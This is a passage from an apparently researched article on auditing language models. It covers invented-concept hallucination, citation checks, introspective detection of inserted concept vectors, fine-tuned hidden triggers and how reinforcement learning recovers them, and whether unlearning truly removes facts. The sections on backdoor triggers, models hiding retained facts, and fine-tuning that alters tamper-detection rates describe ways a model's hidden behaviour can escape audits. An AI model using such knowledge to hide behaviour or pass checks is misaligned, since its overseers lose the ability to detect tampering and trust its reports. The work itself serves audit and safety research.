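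Across six widely used open models, 16% of replies to the existence question treated the concept as real, compared with 33% of replies about its meaning. These are the results for a smaller set of invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
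| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, almost always answered no when asked directly whether the terms exist, but it gave a place of origin for nearly three-quarters of them. Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when a question presupposes that the concept exists, as "Where was X discovered?" does. An auditor who follows a yes with "What is it, then?" makes the same assumption, so the model may well supply an instance that may be worthless.

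The choice of follow-up question also matters. Llama 3.1 8B gave a meaning for a quarter of the terms but a date for hardly any, so asking for meanings would have seemed to confirm many of its false yeses, while asking for dates would have left most of them unsupported. The difference may be because a model can build a plausible meaning from the words in a term, whereas nothing in "pericline circuit" suggests a year. Asking for dates is no safeguard with Gemma 3 12B, however, which invented them for most of the terms.

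These results also give false-acceptance rates for existence questions, the *f* in the formula for what a yes is worth. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 3% of invented terms as real but 29% of invented entities, such as festivals and elections. Even if it accepted every real item, a yes would multiply the odds that an item is real by only 35 for a term and 3.4 for an entity. An auditor who measured *f* on technical terms and then asked about events would overestimate the value of each yes about tenfold.

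A low *f* can also come from a tendency to decline. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B made up answers least often, but they also declined more questions about common, real concepts than most of the others. The rate at which models declined questions about invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate for rare real concepts (0.76), and much less with the rate for common ones (0.32). Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests. This similarity is a problem for audits, because a refusal may look the same whether the concept is invented or real but rare. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models had encoded most rare facts.

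A model can decline to answer and still say something false. Jung and Gonen checked 64 refusals by hand and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them.

Some of the invented concepts may exist, since a real concept can be missing from any one collection. Human raters also found the invented entities less specific than real ones. The newest commercial models in the study were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, so current models may do better. Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chat products often avoid the error by searching the web, so anyone testing what a model has stored needs to switch search off.

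### Asking for the authors

A follow-up question is more useful if the auditor asks it several times and compares the answers. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, took the idea from police interviews, in which investigators question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. They had each of six models generate 1,000 titles of books and articles on computer science, and used a search engine to check which were real. GPT-4, the best of the six, invented 47% of its titles.

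They then asked each model ten times, using three wordings, whether a title exists. In three other conversations they asked who wrote it, and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. In their example, the model says every time that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but names a different set of authors each time. The existence question includes the title but not the authors, so the authors are the instance the model has to supply.

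For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, comparing the model's answers about who wrote a paper separated real titles from invented ones better than asking whether the paper exists. For GPT-4, the two methods were about equally good. Given one real and one invented title, comparing authors ranked the real one higher 88% of the time, and the best wording of the existence question did so 89% of the time. Combining the methods worked best for every model. That makes sense if the two kinds of question fail on different titles, since a model that says yes to any plausible title can still contradict itself about the authors.

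The method can fail in both directions. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, all three times it was asked, named the same authors, Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title, about exploratory data analysis, it named John Tukey twice out of three times, because Tukey wrote the classic book on that subject. A model could also recognize a real title but be unable to name its authors. Agrawal and colleagues gave a reply without a list of authors the lowest score, so a model that declined to answer scored no better than one that invented three different lists.

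These models are long out of date, and newer ones may invent fewer references. But the Hillier and Lieberman error came from a specific association rather than general weakness. The model strongly associated a subject with two names, which was mostly correct but didn't quite fit this question.

### Why wrong answers can be consistent

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied errors of this kind in Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model of similar size. In their example, a model wrongly says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city appear together so often. They contrast this with a model that says a woman called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland when it has no information about her.

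To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the question and measured how much the model's output changed. They counted an error as *associated* with the name if the output changed more than the average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B got 3,506 of 12,293 questions right. Of its errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were not. Associated errors were more common for well-known people. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were other errors.

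Cheang and colleagues then tried to detect the errors using the model's activations, the probability of its answer and the subject's popularity. For Llama, these methods ranked a right answer above an unassociated error 86–93% of the time. For associated errors, the figure fell to 48–69%, and the answer's probability did no better than chance. They conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true.

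They also trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and about 30% of those it had answered correctly. So it was no more likely to decline a question that led to an associated error than one it had answered correctly. Training on the associated errors themselves raised the 28% only to 33%.

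Part of the similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if the name affected it strongly, and the name tends to affect correct answers strongly too. But associated errors and correct answers also looked alike in tests they had not used for the sorting, such as disrupting the activations at the name itself.

This result and *Inside-Out* can both be right, because the probe in *Inside-Out* compared different answers to the same question, while most of the detectors here used the way the model processed a question to predict whether its answer would be right. A model could easily contain information that favours Honolulu over Chicago and still show no sign beforehand that it will answer Chicago.

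Llama concentrated its probability on a few answers both when it was right and when it made an associated error, so asking again will usually produce the same name. Cheang and colleagues report that methods based on comparing repeated answers also had trouble distinguishing correct answers from associated errors. They did not test asking the model how confident it was.

### Weak memories behind inconsistent answers

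The opposite mistake is to treat inconsistent answers as proof that a model knows nothing. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a model gives answer *i*, the probability that two fresh answers agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose a model names the right author of a paper 20% of the time and each of 80 wrong names 1% of the time. Two of its answers then agree only about 5% of the time. A second model has no information about the paper and picks evenly from 20 names common in the field. Its answers also agree 5% of the time, so comparing pairs of answers can't distinguish the two models.

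Counting how often each name appears can distinguish the two models. Over 100 answers, the first model will give the right author about 20 times and no other name more than a few times. The second will give each of its 20 names about five times. An auditor who asks often enough and looks for a name that appears much more often than the others can therefore find a weak memory that a consistency score would miss.

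But a name can also stand out because of a false association, as "BMW" did for the Volvo B58, and the counts alone don't reveal the difference.

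## Can a model tell that it has been altered without saying how?

The questions so far have concerned the outside world, but an auditor may also need to ask a model about itself. Knowing that someone has tampered with a model would help the auditor, even if the model can't describe the change. Such a model would have partial knowledge, because it could correctly say that it had been altered but couldn't support its answer. Researchers test for this by altering a model themselves, so that they know the right answer. Some change its activations while it processes a question, and others fine-tune it to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears.

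### Inserting a concept

Suppose researchers want to insert the concept of bread. They record the activations at one layer while the model processes a request to talk about bread, then subtract the average activations for the same request about other topics. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread. In a new conversation that doesn't mention bread, they add this vector to the activations *h* at the same layer:

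$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The strength α controls how much the insertion affects the model. If α is very high, the model may write about bread whatever the question is. At lower strengths, the researchers ask whether the model notices an inserted thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A model can answer one half of this question correctly and fail the other. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, therefore use four rates:

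| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection | Trials with an insertion in which the model says it notices one |
| False positives | Trials without an insertion in which the model says it notices one |
| Detection with identification | Trials with an insertion in which the model says it notices one and names the right concept |
| Forced identification | Trials with an insertion in which the researchers write the yes themselves and the model, continuing from there, names the right concept |

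For this existence question, *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. Forced identification measures what a model can name when it doesn't have to decide whether to say yes.

The inserted vector pushes the model towards the word "bread", so the model may name the concept without detecting anything unusual. It is harder to explain why the model would report an insertion, because the vector has no direct connection with that idea.

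### Claude Opus 4.1

Lindsey (2025) introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and ran it on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, using 50 randomly chosen words. He first told each model that he could insert thoughts into its activations. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and said yes before mentioning it. The rule about order excludes replies in which a model drifts into writing about amphitheatres, for example, and infers from its own text that something is wrong.

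Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey inserted the concept about two-thirds of the way through the network at a suitable strength. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to notice one. These tests predate the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better or worse.

The model usually said it noticed nothing after weak insertions, and it lost track of the question or wrote garbled text after very strong ones. It could also deny an insertion that was plainly affecting it. For example, when "ocean" was inserted, it replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. An auditor who recorded only the denial would miss the evidence in the rest of the reply.

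Lindsey also inserted random vectors, which have no known meaning. These had to be larger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 out of 100. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as normal ones at the right strength. In both cases, the model named concepts such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania" with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made up these names, although it may still have detected the insertions.

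### Noticing without naming

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, measured detection and naming separately in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. At a fairly low insertion strength, the model detected 10.8% of insertions and also named the concept correctly in 4.6%. It therefore failed to name the concept correctly in 57% of the insertions it detected.

The researchers suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. When they removed a direction in the activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusal, detection rose to 63.8% and detection with the right name to 24.1%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The model still failed to give the right name in 62% of its detections, so the change made it much more likely to report insertions without making its reports more specific.

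Noticing and naming an inserted concept also depended on different parts of the network. Detection was best when the researchers inserted the concept in the middle layers, whereas forced identification improved as they moved the insertion towards the last layers. Macar and colleagues then split the later computation into features and found some, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" by default. An insertion activates a very large number of other features that each weakly suppress the gates. If the combined suppression is strong enough, the model can answer "yes".

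Resetting the strongest gates to their normal level cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model could still name many concepts that it no longer reported detecting.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) make the stronger claim that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Llama noticed 31.7% of all insertions and correctly named the concept in 12.9%, so it failed to name the concept correctly in 59% of the insertions it noticed.

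Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple". This looks like a default answer, because Qwen also gives it almost every time it is asked to name a word. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%, although Llama rarely gives that answer when asked to name a word.

The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem. Lederman and Mahowald told the grading model to accept any related word, such as "animal" for "deer", so near misses counted as correct and only unrelated guesses were marked wrong. The wrong guesses still show that Qwen very often had no usable information about the inserted concept, but they don't show that this was always the case.

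Two of their other experiments avoid this problem by changing naming and detection separately. In one, they made the inserted word the model's whole previous reply, so the word was visible in the conversation. This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gains were 18 percentage points for naming and 11 for detection.

In the other experiment, they stopped the insertion just before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the insertion had been in a later layer. For layers 20 to 40, mentions did not fall significantly. Those include the layers where Lederman and Mahowald consider the yeses most credible, so the experiment gives their conclusion the least support in the layers most important to it.

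### Asking after the insertion has ended

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during a first exchange, then removed the insertion before asking in a second exchange whether the model detected an inserted thought. Information about the concept could still reach the answer, because a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them when it processes later ones. The researchers had fixed the wording of the first exchange, including the model's reply, so the model could not infer the insertion from anything it had written.

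They measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers. It was 0.2% without an insertion and 0.3% with one, so an auditor reading sampled answers would have seen nearly all denials. But when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8% without an insertion and 39.9% with one.

The model's activations showed signs of the insertion even without the document. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. After an insertion, the probability of "yes" rose strongly in the later layers, then dropped in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their two models on trials where the answer was "no". A model that answers "no" may therefore still carry a trace of the alteration.

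To test whether the model could name the inserted concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had it choose from a numbered list of nine. With the best of their 24 prompts, it chose "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never chose "cats" or "bread" when those were correct. They summarize such results as mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the inserted concept. Perfect choices would give 3.17 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 9), and the model reached 1.66. They read these choices from a layer just before the output, where the information was strongest.

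This result does not necessarily contradict Lederman and Mahowald's, because the two teams tested different abilities. A model needs only recognition to choose from nine concepts, but it needs recall to name one without a list. Lederman and Mahowald also object that the effects of an insertion can last without the model recognizing that they come from an insertion. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and note that the model was best at naming concepts with a prompt for which it detected insertions no better than chance.

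The teams disagree about how closely detecting an alteration is connected to naming the concept involved. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve naming (a correlation of 0.68), which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take as a sign of a common capacity, but they found no significant correlation in two larger models. Macar and colleagues see mostly separate mechanisms with some overlap. None of these results supports treating a model's failure to name the concept as proof that its "yes" was false.

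### Does an insertion simply produce more yeses?

An insertion might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Victor Godet, whose work Macar and colleagues summarize, found this effect in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model. Insertions shifted its answers towards yes by similar amounts when he asked about inserted thoughts and when he asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. But he later found that the model could detect insertions better than chance in a task without yes/no answers, so the bias was not the whole explanation.

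To check whether insertions make a model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey inserted concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald mostly got the same result with 20 blunt questions, but they also tried false claims that more closely resembled the question about insertions. With a strong insertion at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of its coherent replies. In 16%, it agreed that someone was inserting thoughts into a cow, which it never did without an insertion. At many layers, it also reported insertions as often in another model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself.

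Blunt factual questions are therefore too easy a control. Lederman and Mahowald still think that some detection is genuine, because at layers such as 30 the model reported insertions in itself more often than it accepted any of the false claims. They are more cautious than in an earlier version of their paper, which treated the gap between a model's reports about itself and about another model as evidence of direct access. The prompt about the other model was longer, and when they made the prompts about the model itself similarly long, the rate of "yes" answers for early layers fell to a similar level.

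Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the effect depended on how clear the answer was. Insertions changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change for the question about insertions was 39.1 points. With several prompts, however, the probability changed more for the misconception questions than for the question about insertions. An insertion may therefore make a model more likely to say "yes" mainly when it is already unsure.

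Macar and colleagues tested a more specific explanation, that some concept vectors point in a direction that promotes answering yes. If so, reversing a vector should push the model towards no. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected when inserted, subtracted one vector from the other, and inserted both the difference and its reverse. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an insertion in both cases, which a single yes direction can't explain.

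But many of their gate features are active in negative answers to questions in general, so suppressing them might bias the model toward answering yes more broadly, including to false claims about hands and cows.

### Detecting oddity in the prompt

A model that responds specifically to something unusual may still be unable to tell an insertion from other oddities. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that most of these tests compare insertions only with normal trials. They added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model to be obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations.

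Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the usual trials, but both also often reported an insertion when the only oddity was in the prompt. Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose "insertion" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general.

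What causes a model to answer yes when asked if it has been altered matters more to an auditor than whether detection counts as introspection. A yes that appears only after someone has altered the activations is evidence of the alteration, even if it comes from a bias that the alteration caused. If an odd prompt can produce the same yes, the auditor's own questions may be responsible. In that case, false-positive rates measured with plain prompts will underestimate the rate in an audit that uses role play or strange instructions.

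### Triggers planted by fine-tuning

An inserted vector changes the activations while the model is processing the question or the text before it. Fine-tuning a hidden trigger into a model changes its parameters permanently, but the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. An ordinary interview may therefore give the model little to detect, so detection rates from insertion experiments don't apply to hidden triggers.

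The two models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned in this way scored zero when they tried to name their triggers. The score treats a guess *s′* and the true trigger *s* as sets of words or other pieces of text, and divides what they share by everything that appears in either:

$$J = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

If the trigger were "blue lantern" and the guess "red lantern", the two phrases would share one of their three distinct words, for a score of 1/3. The researchers took the best score among several guesses for each of 100 prompts and averaged these scores. This method favors the model, because picking the best guess requires knowing the trigger.

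Shen and colleagues attribute the zero scores to the reversal curse, which also makes reverse questions about world facts difficult. The way they trained the models shows why it would apply here. Fine-tuning minimizes

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(r_t \mid c,\, r_{<t})$$

where *c* is the prompt, including any trigger, and *r*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* of the response. The trigger appears only as something given. Training makes the misbehaviour more likely after the trigger, but never directly rewards the model for producing the trigger itself. The model can thus learn to respond to a phrase without learning to state it.

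The obvious remedy is to add reversed examples, which train the model to produce the prompt when given the response. In the two models, this raised the score only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. Shen and colleagues note that Jan Betley and colleagues had more success with larger models, including GPT-4o. But Betley's team used simpler triggers and a different test. They showed the model an example of the misbehaviour, had it write a prompt, and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in that prompt. This task is close to what the reversed examples teach.

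Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to ten prompts and measured how often a fixed copy of the altered model misbehaved. Guesses that caused more misbehaviour received a higher reward, with a bonus for short guesses. The reward never used the true trigger. Because almost all early guesses failed, the researchers also stored the promising ones and reused them in later training steps.

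After this training, models given five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1 on five kinds of planted trigger, compared with at most 0.008 before. In four of the five cases, success came abruptly. The low end of the range understates the result, because one model scored about 0.55 for proposing half of a long repetitive trigger, and that half was enough to cause the misbehaviour.

The trained models, which Shen and colleagues describe as self-aware, may have found the triggers partly by trial and error. Training allowed about 8,000 guesses (100 prompts, ten passes and eight guesses each time), and a partly correct guess could earn a reward that led to better guesses. The triggers also came from published research, which may have been in the models' training data. Testing an unaltered model's guesses on the altered model would show how much of the success comes from search. If the unaltered model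 found the triggers just as quickly, the altered model's parameters would not have supplied them.

An auditor may not care which explanation is right, since the method finds a working trigger either way. But the method requires permission to train the model and an idea of what misbehaviour to look for, so it goes well beyond questioning. A working phrase also may not be the planted one. The model trained to write insecure code produced many other phrases that had the same effect as its trigger.

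These experiments do not show whether a model can tell that it has been altered. The researchers asked each model to decide whether someone had planted a trigger in it, but they scored only the trigger the model proposed. That score gives neither a detection rate for altered models nor a false-positive rate for unaltered ones.

### What a report of "something different" is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has inserted a concept, and the model then reports a change but can't identify it. The last column gives a rough estimate, based on the measured rates, of the probability that a concept was inserted.

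| Model and conditions | Yes with insertion | Yes without | Probability after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, test explained | about 20% or more | 0 of 100 | about 43% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked only about anything unusual | 42% | 20% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B before later training | about 40% | 42% | just under 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 64% | 7% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, test explained | 0.3% | 0.2% | 14% |
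| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanatory document | 40% | 0.8% | 85% |

The Opus figure of 43% accounts for a possible false-positive rate of 3%, which is compatible with seeing no false positives in 100 trials. It also counts only trials in which the model said yes and gave the right name, so the detection rate may be higher than 20%. These rates come from layers and strengths that the researchers chose because they worked well, or in Pearson-Vogel's case from nine hand-picked concepts, so an auditor can't expect an unknown alteration to be equally noticeable.

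The second row is closest to an ordinary audit, because Lindsey did not tell the model that he might insert anything. Opus 4.1 reported something unusual in a fifth of trials without an insertion. It did so twice as often with an insertion, but only 2 of the 50 replies showed signs that it had registered the concept, so a yes by itself is little evidence of an alteration. Explaining the test makes a yes more informative, but the auditor must first guess what kind of alteration to ask about.

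The low false-positive rates depend on training. Before its later training, Gemma answered yes about as often without an insertion as with one. Macar and colleagues found that OLMo, an open model with published copies from several stages of training, first distinguished the two cases after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Someone who fine-tunes a model to hide a behaviour could also change these rates, even without meaning to.

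Pearson-Vogel's document doesn't help every model either. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy, averaged over trials with and without insertions, from 75% to 38%. At 38%, the model said yes about 24 percentage points more often without an insertion than with one, so a yes was evidence against an insertion. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected insertions with 84% accuracy when the researchers falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its parameters, compared with 70% when they described the insertion correctly. Its yes therefore didn't show how the model had been altered.

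A "no" is even weaker evidence. If Opus 4.1 detects 20% of insertions and never gives a false positive, a "no" lowers the probability of an insertion only from 10% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without the document, a "no" barely changes the probability.

The largest practical difficulty is measuring *f* for the suspect model, because the auditor needs an unaltered version. If the developer can supply one, the auditor can put the same questions to both versions many times and compare how often each answers yes. A difference could justify a closer inspection even if neither version ever names a change. Without an unaltered version, the auditor has to use another model's rate, and the rates in the table range from zero to 42%.

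## Does failure to state a fact show that it has been removed?

Developers sometimes alter a model to remove a fact, and an auditor may then have to check that the fact is gone. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove specified knowledge from a finished model, such as a person's private details, copyrighted text or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Training a new model without the material would be more certain to work, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request.

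The developer assembles a *forget set* *D*<sub>f</sub> of material to remove and a *retain set* *D*<sub>r</sub> of material to keep, then adjusts the parameters θ to minimize

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here ℓ<sub>f</sub> is low when the model no longer responds to the forget set as it used to, ℓ<sub>r</sub> is low when it still handles the retain set well, and λ sets the balance between the two. The methods differ mainly in ℓ<sub>f</sub>. *Gradient ascent* lowers the probability of the text in the forget set. *Refusal training* teaches the model to answer "I don't know". *Obfuscation* trains it on false information about the same people or events. *RMU* pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector. All of these methods change how the model responds to particular texts, without necessarily removing the fact.

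### How a model can pass with the fact still in place

Suppose a model gives "Oasis" a probability of 60% when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. Unlearning lowers this to 1% and raises the probability of a refusal to 95%, so the model almost never names the band. But if it gives "the Stone Roses" only 0.1%, it may still pick Oasis when offered both names. In this case, the developer has created the familiar gap between recall and recognition.

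*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) measures forgetting from probabilities because a model that answers wrongly can still give the right answer a noticeable probability. It also describes how unlearning led a model to answer yes and then name an invented title. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answer sentence and left the name itself largely intact.

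In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made an early attempt to remove a language model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic terms replaced the books' own. To measure success, they used GPT-4 to judge how well the model continued Harry Potter passages, and this "Familiarity" score fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then gave the altered model trivia questions. It did better than the original model on short-answer questions and only a little worse on questions with two options.

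Lynch and colleagues suggest that Familiarity unduly favored the method, because a high score requires the kind of Harry Potter vocabulary that the training had taught the model to avoid. The short-answer questions were also open questions, so failing one kind of open prompt did not even predict failing another.

### The same models in different formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) later compared question formats more systematically in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. They tried to remove facts about 200 famous people and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Refusal training lowered the probability by 58% on open questions (which resembled the training examples), 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple choice. They point out that training can suppress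 "1947" as Stephen King's birth year without suppressing "A", the letter beside 1947 in a list of options.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of question to test versions of Llama-3.1-8B from which knowledge of certain people had supposedly been removed. One version was made with WHP+, an obfuscation method. Another was made with the paper's own method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability.

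| Result | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, overlap with the right answer (out of 100) | 53 | 21 | 11 |
| Open questions, refusals | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| True statements accepted | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| False statements accepted | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |
| Right choices among five options (chance is 20%) | 74% | 37% | 19% |

The overlap score counts shared words, so a wrong answer that repeats the question still earns points. The WHP+ model answered yes to everything about the people it was meant to forget, so its yes answers carried no information. The five-option questions show that it had kept some knowledge. After the usual correction for guessing, it recognized about 21% of the answers, compared with 68% for the original model.

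The scores behind that average differ greatly between people. Sun and colleagues unlearned five pairs of people separately, and the WHP+ model's scores on the five options ranged from 18% to 72%. The original model had scored 49% for the pair at 72%. A developer who promised removal to each person could not rely on the average.

DF-MCQ scored at chance on multiple choice partly because it was trained on that format. Its yes/no results are better evidence of whether the facts were removed, because that format was new to it. It still accepted true statements somewhat more often than false ones, but with only 23 true statements, the difference could easily be due to chance.

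Multiple choice can also make removal look more complete than it is. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On four-option questions, the model scored 27% after RMU and 28% after NPO, a more stable relative of gradient ascent. Guessing would score 25%, so both methods looked successful. When the model had to write its answers, the share containing the right answer fell from 70% to 16% with RMU and to 2% with NPO.

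NPO's 2% doesn't show that it removed more than RMU did. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the NPO model just repeated a meaningless string. It also scored only 46% on a general knowledge test, compared with 60% for the RMU model. A model that can't write sentences will fail any open question, whatever it has stored. RMU's 16% is hard to interpret too. In the same example, the original model's written answer begins with an option letter, which suggests that the prompt included the options. If so, some of the 16% may be guesses.

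The wording of a question can matter as much as its format. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from computer science papers and trained OLMo-3-7B to forget one set. Accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on that set, but only from 89% to 88% on the other.

The contrast is sharpest on the true/false questions, with 67% errors on the set used for unlearning and none on the other. An answering bias could explain this. In the examples Paul and colleagues print, each claim has one true statement and one false one. If the true statements went into one set and the false ones into the other, a model that had only learned to answer "false" would produce the same pattern. The reverse experiment fits this explanation, because unlearning the other set produced 50% errors on that set and 1% on the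 first.

Paul and colleagues controlled for a similar bias in multiple choice by putting the options of ten questions in every possible order. Accuracy fell from 95% to 47% after unlearning, so unlearning had made the model worse at identifying the correct answers, not just changed which letter it tended to choose. But 47% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Training on other facts

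A model may fail in every format tried and still contain the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that has truly lost the fact should have ended up with the same parameters, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, with *Y* for the answer and *U*(θ) for the parameters after unlearning, the mutual information between them must be zero:

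$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them and question it about the rest. The retraining can't teach the remaining facts, because knowing the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another. If the right answers return, the model must have kept the information. The *recovery rate* compares the altered model with the original after the same retraining:

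$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. This rate includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had still survived. For example, if the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, 88% recovery would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original's margin over chance.

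The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. For two of the three unlearning methods, accuracy after retraining was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% after similar retraining, so there was little sign that the information remained. Tests on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts from a model's original training.

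Deeb and Roger also built a model that they knew still held the birthdays but hid them. Retraining raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect hidden facts. They warn that the test could still fail if the model hid each fact in a different way, since undoing one would not undo the others. The scoring method also matters. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that retraining restored performance when the researchers scored the option letter, but not to a similar degree when they scored the option's text.

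### What a pass rules out

Lynch and colleagues trained probes on the Harry Potter model, and on easy questions the probes found the right answers as accurately as they did in the original model. A probe that finds nothing is less conclusive, because it reads only the activations that a particular text produces, and the parameters may hold more than that text activates. Deeb and Roger note that probes did poorly on models altered with RMU, although others had recovered the supposedly removed knowledge by changing the prompts.

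Activations can also show that a model treats material it was trained to forget differently from material it never saw. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, activations for retained and never-seen material were close together after gradient ascent, but those for the forget set were far from both. The model had apparently learned to recognize the forget set and suppress its answers, rather than having the material erased.

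| Test | What a pass rules out | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | That the model readily states the fact when asked in those wordings | The model recognizes the fact, states it in other wordings or can no longer write properly |
| Multiple choice or yes/no | That it can pick out or confirm the fact in that format | Unlearning suppressed the option letters, or an answering bias hides what the model can distinguish |
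| Probe | That this probe can read the fact from the activations tested | The parameters hold the fact, but those texts don't activate it |
| Retraining on other facts | That the model hides the facts in a shared way that this retraining undoes | It hides each fact separately, or the retraining was too weak |

If a model cannot answer a question after unlearning, this counts as evidence that the fact was removed only if the original model could answer the same question.

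### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims to have removed 200 facts about a company from a model. An auditor asks an open question about each fact, and the model gets 4 right (2%). When the auditor offers four possible answers to each question, the model gets 120 right (60%). As a control, the auditor writes 200 similar questions about companies founded after the model's training cutoff, choosing the possible answers in the same way. The model gets 50 right (25%).

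The control score equals chance, so the options don't seem to give away the answers. The usual correction for guessing gives

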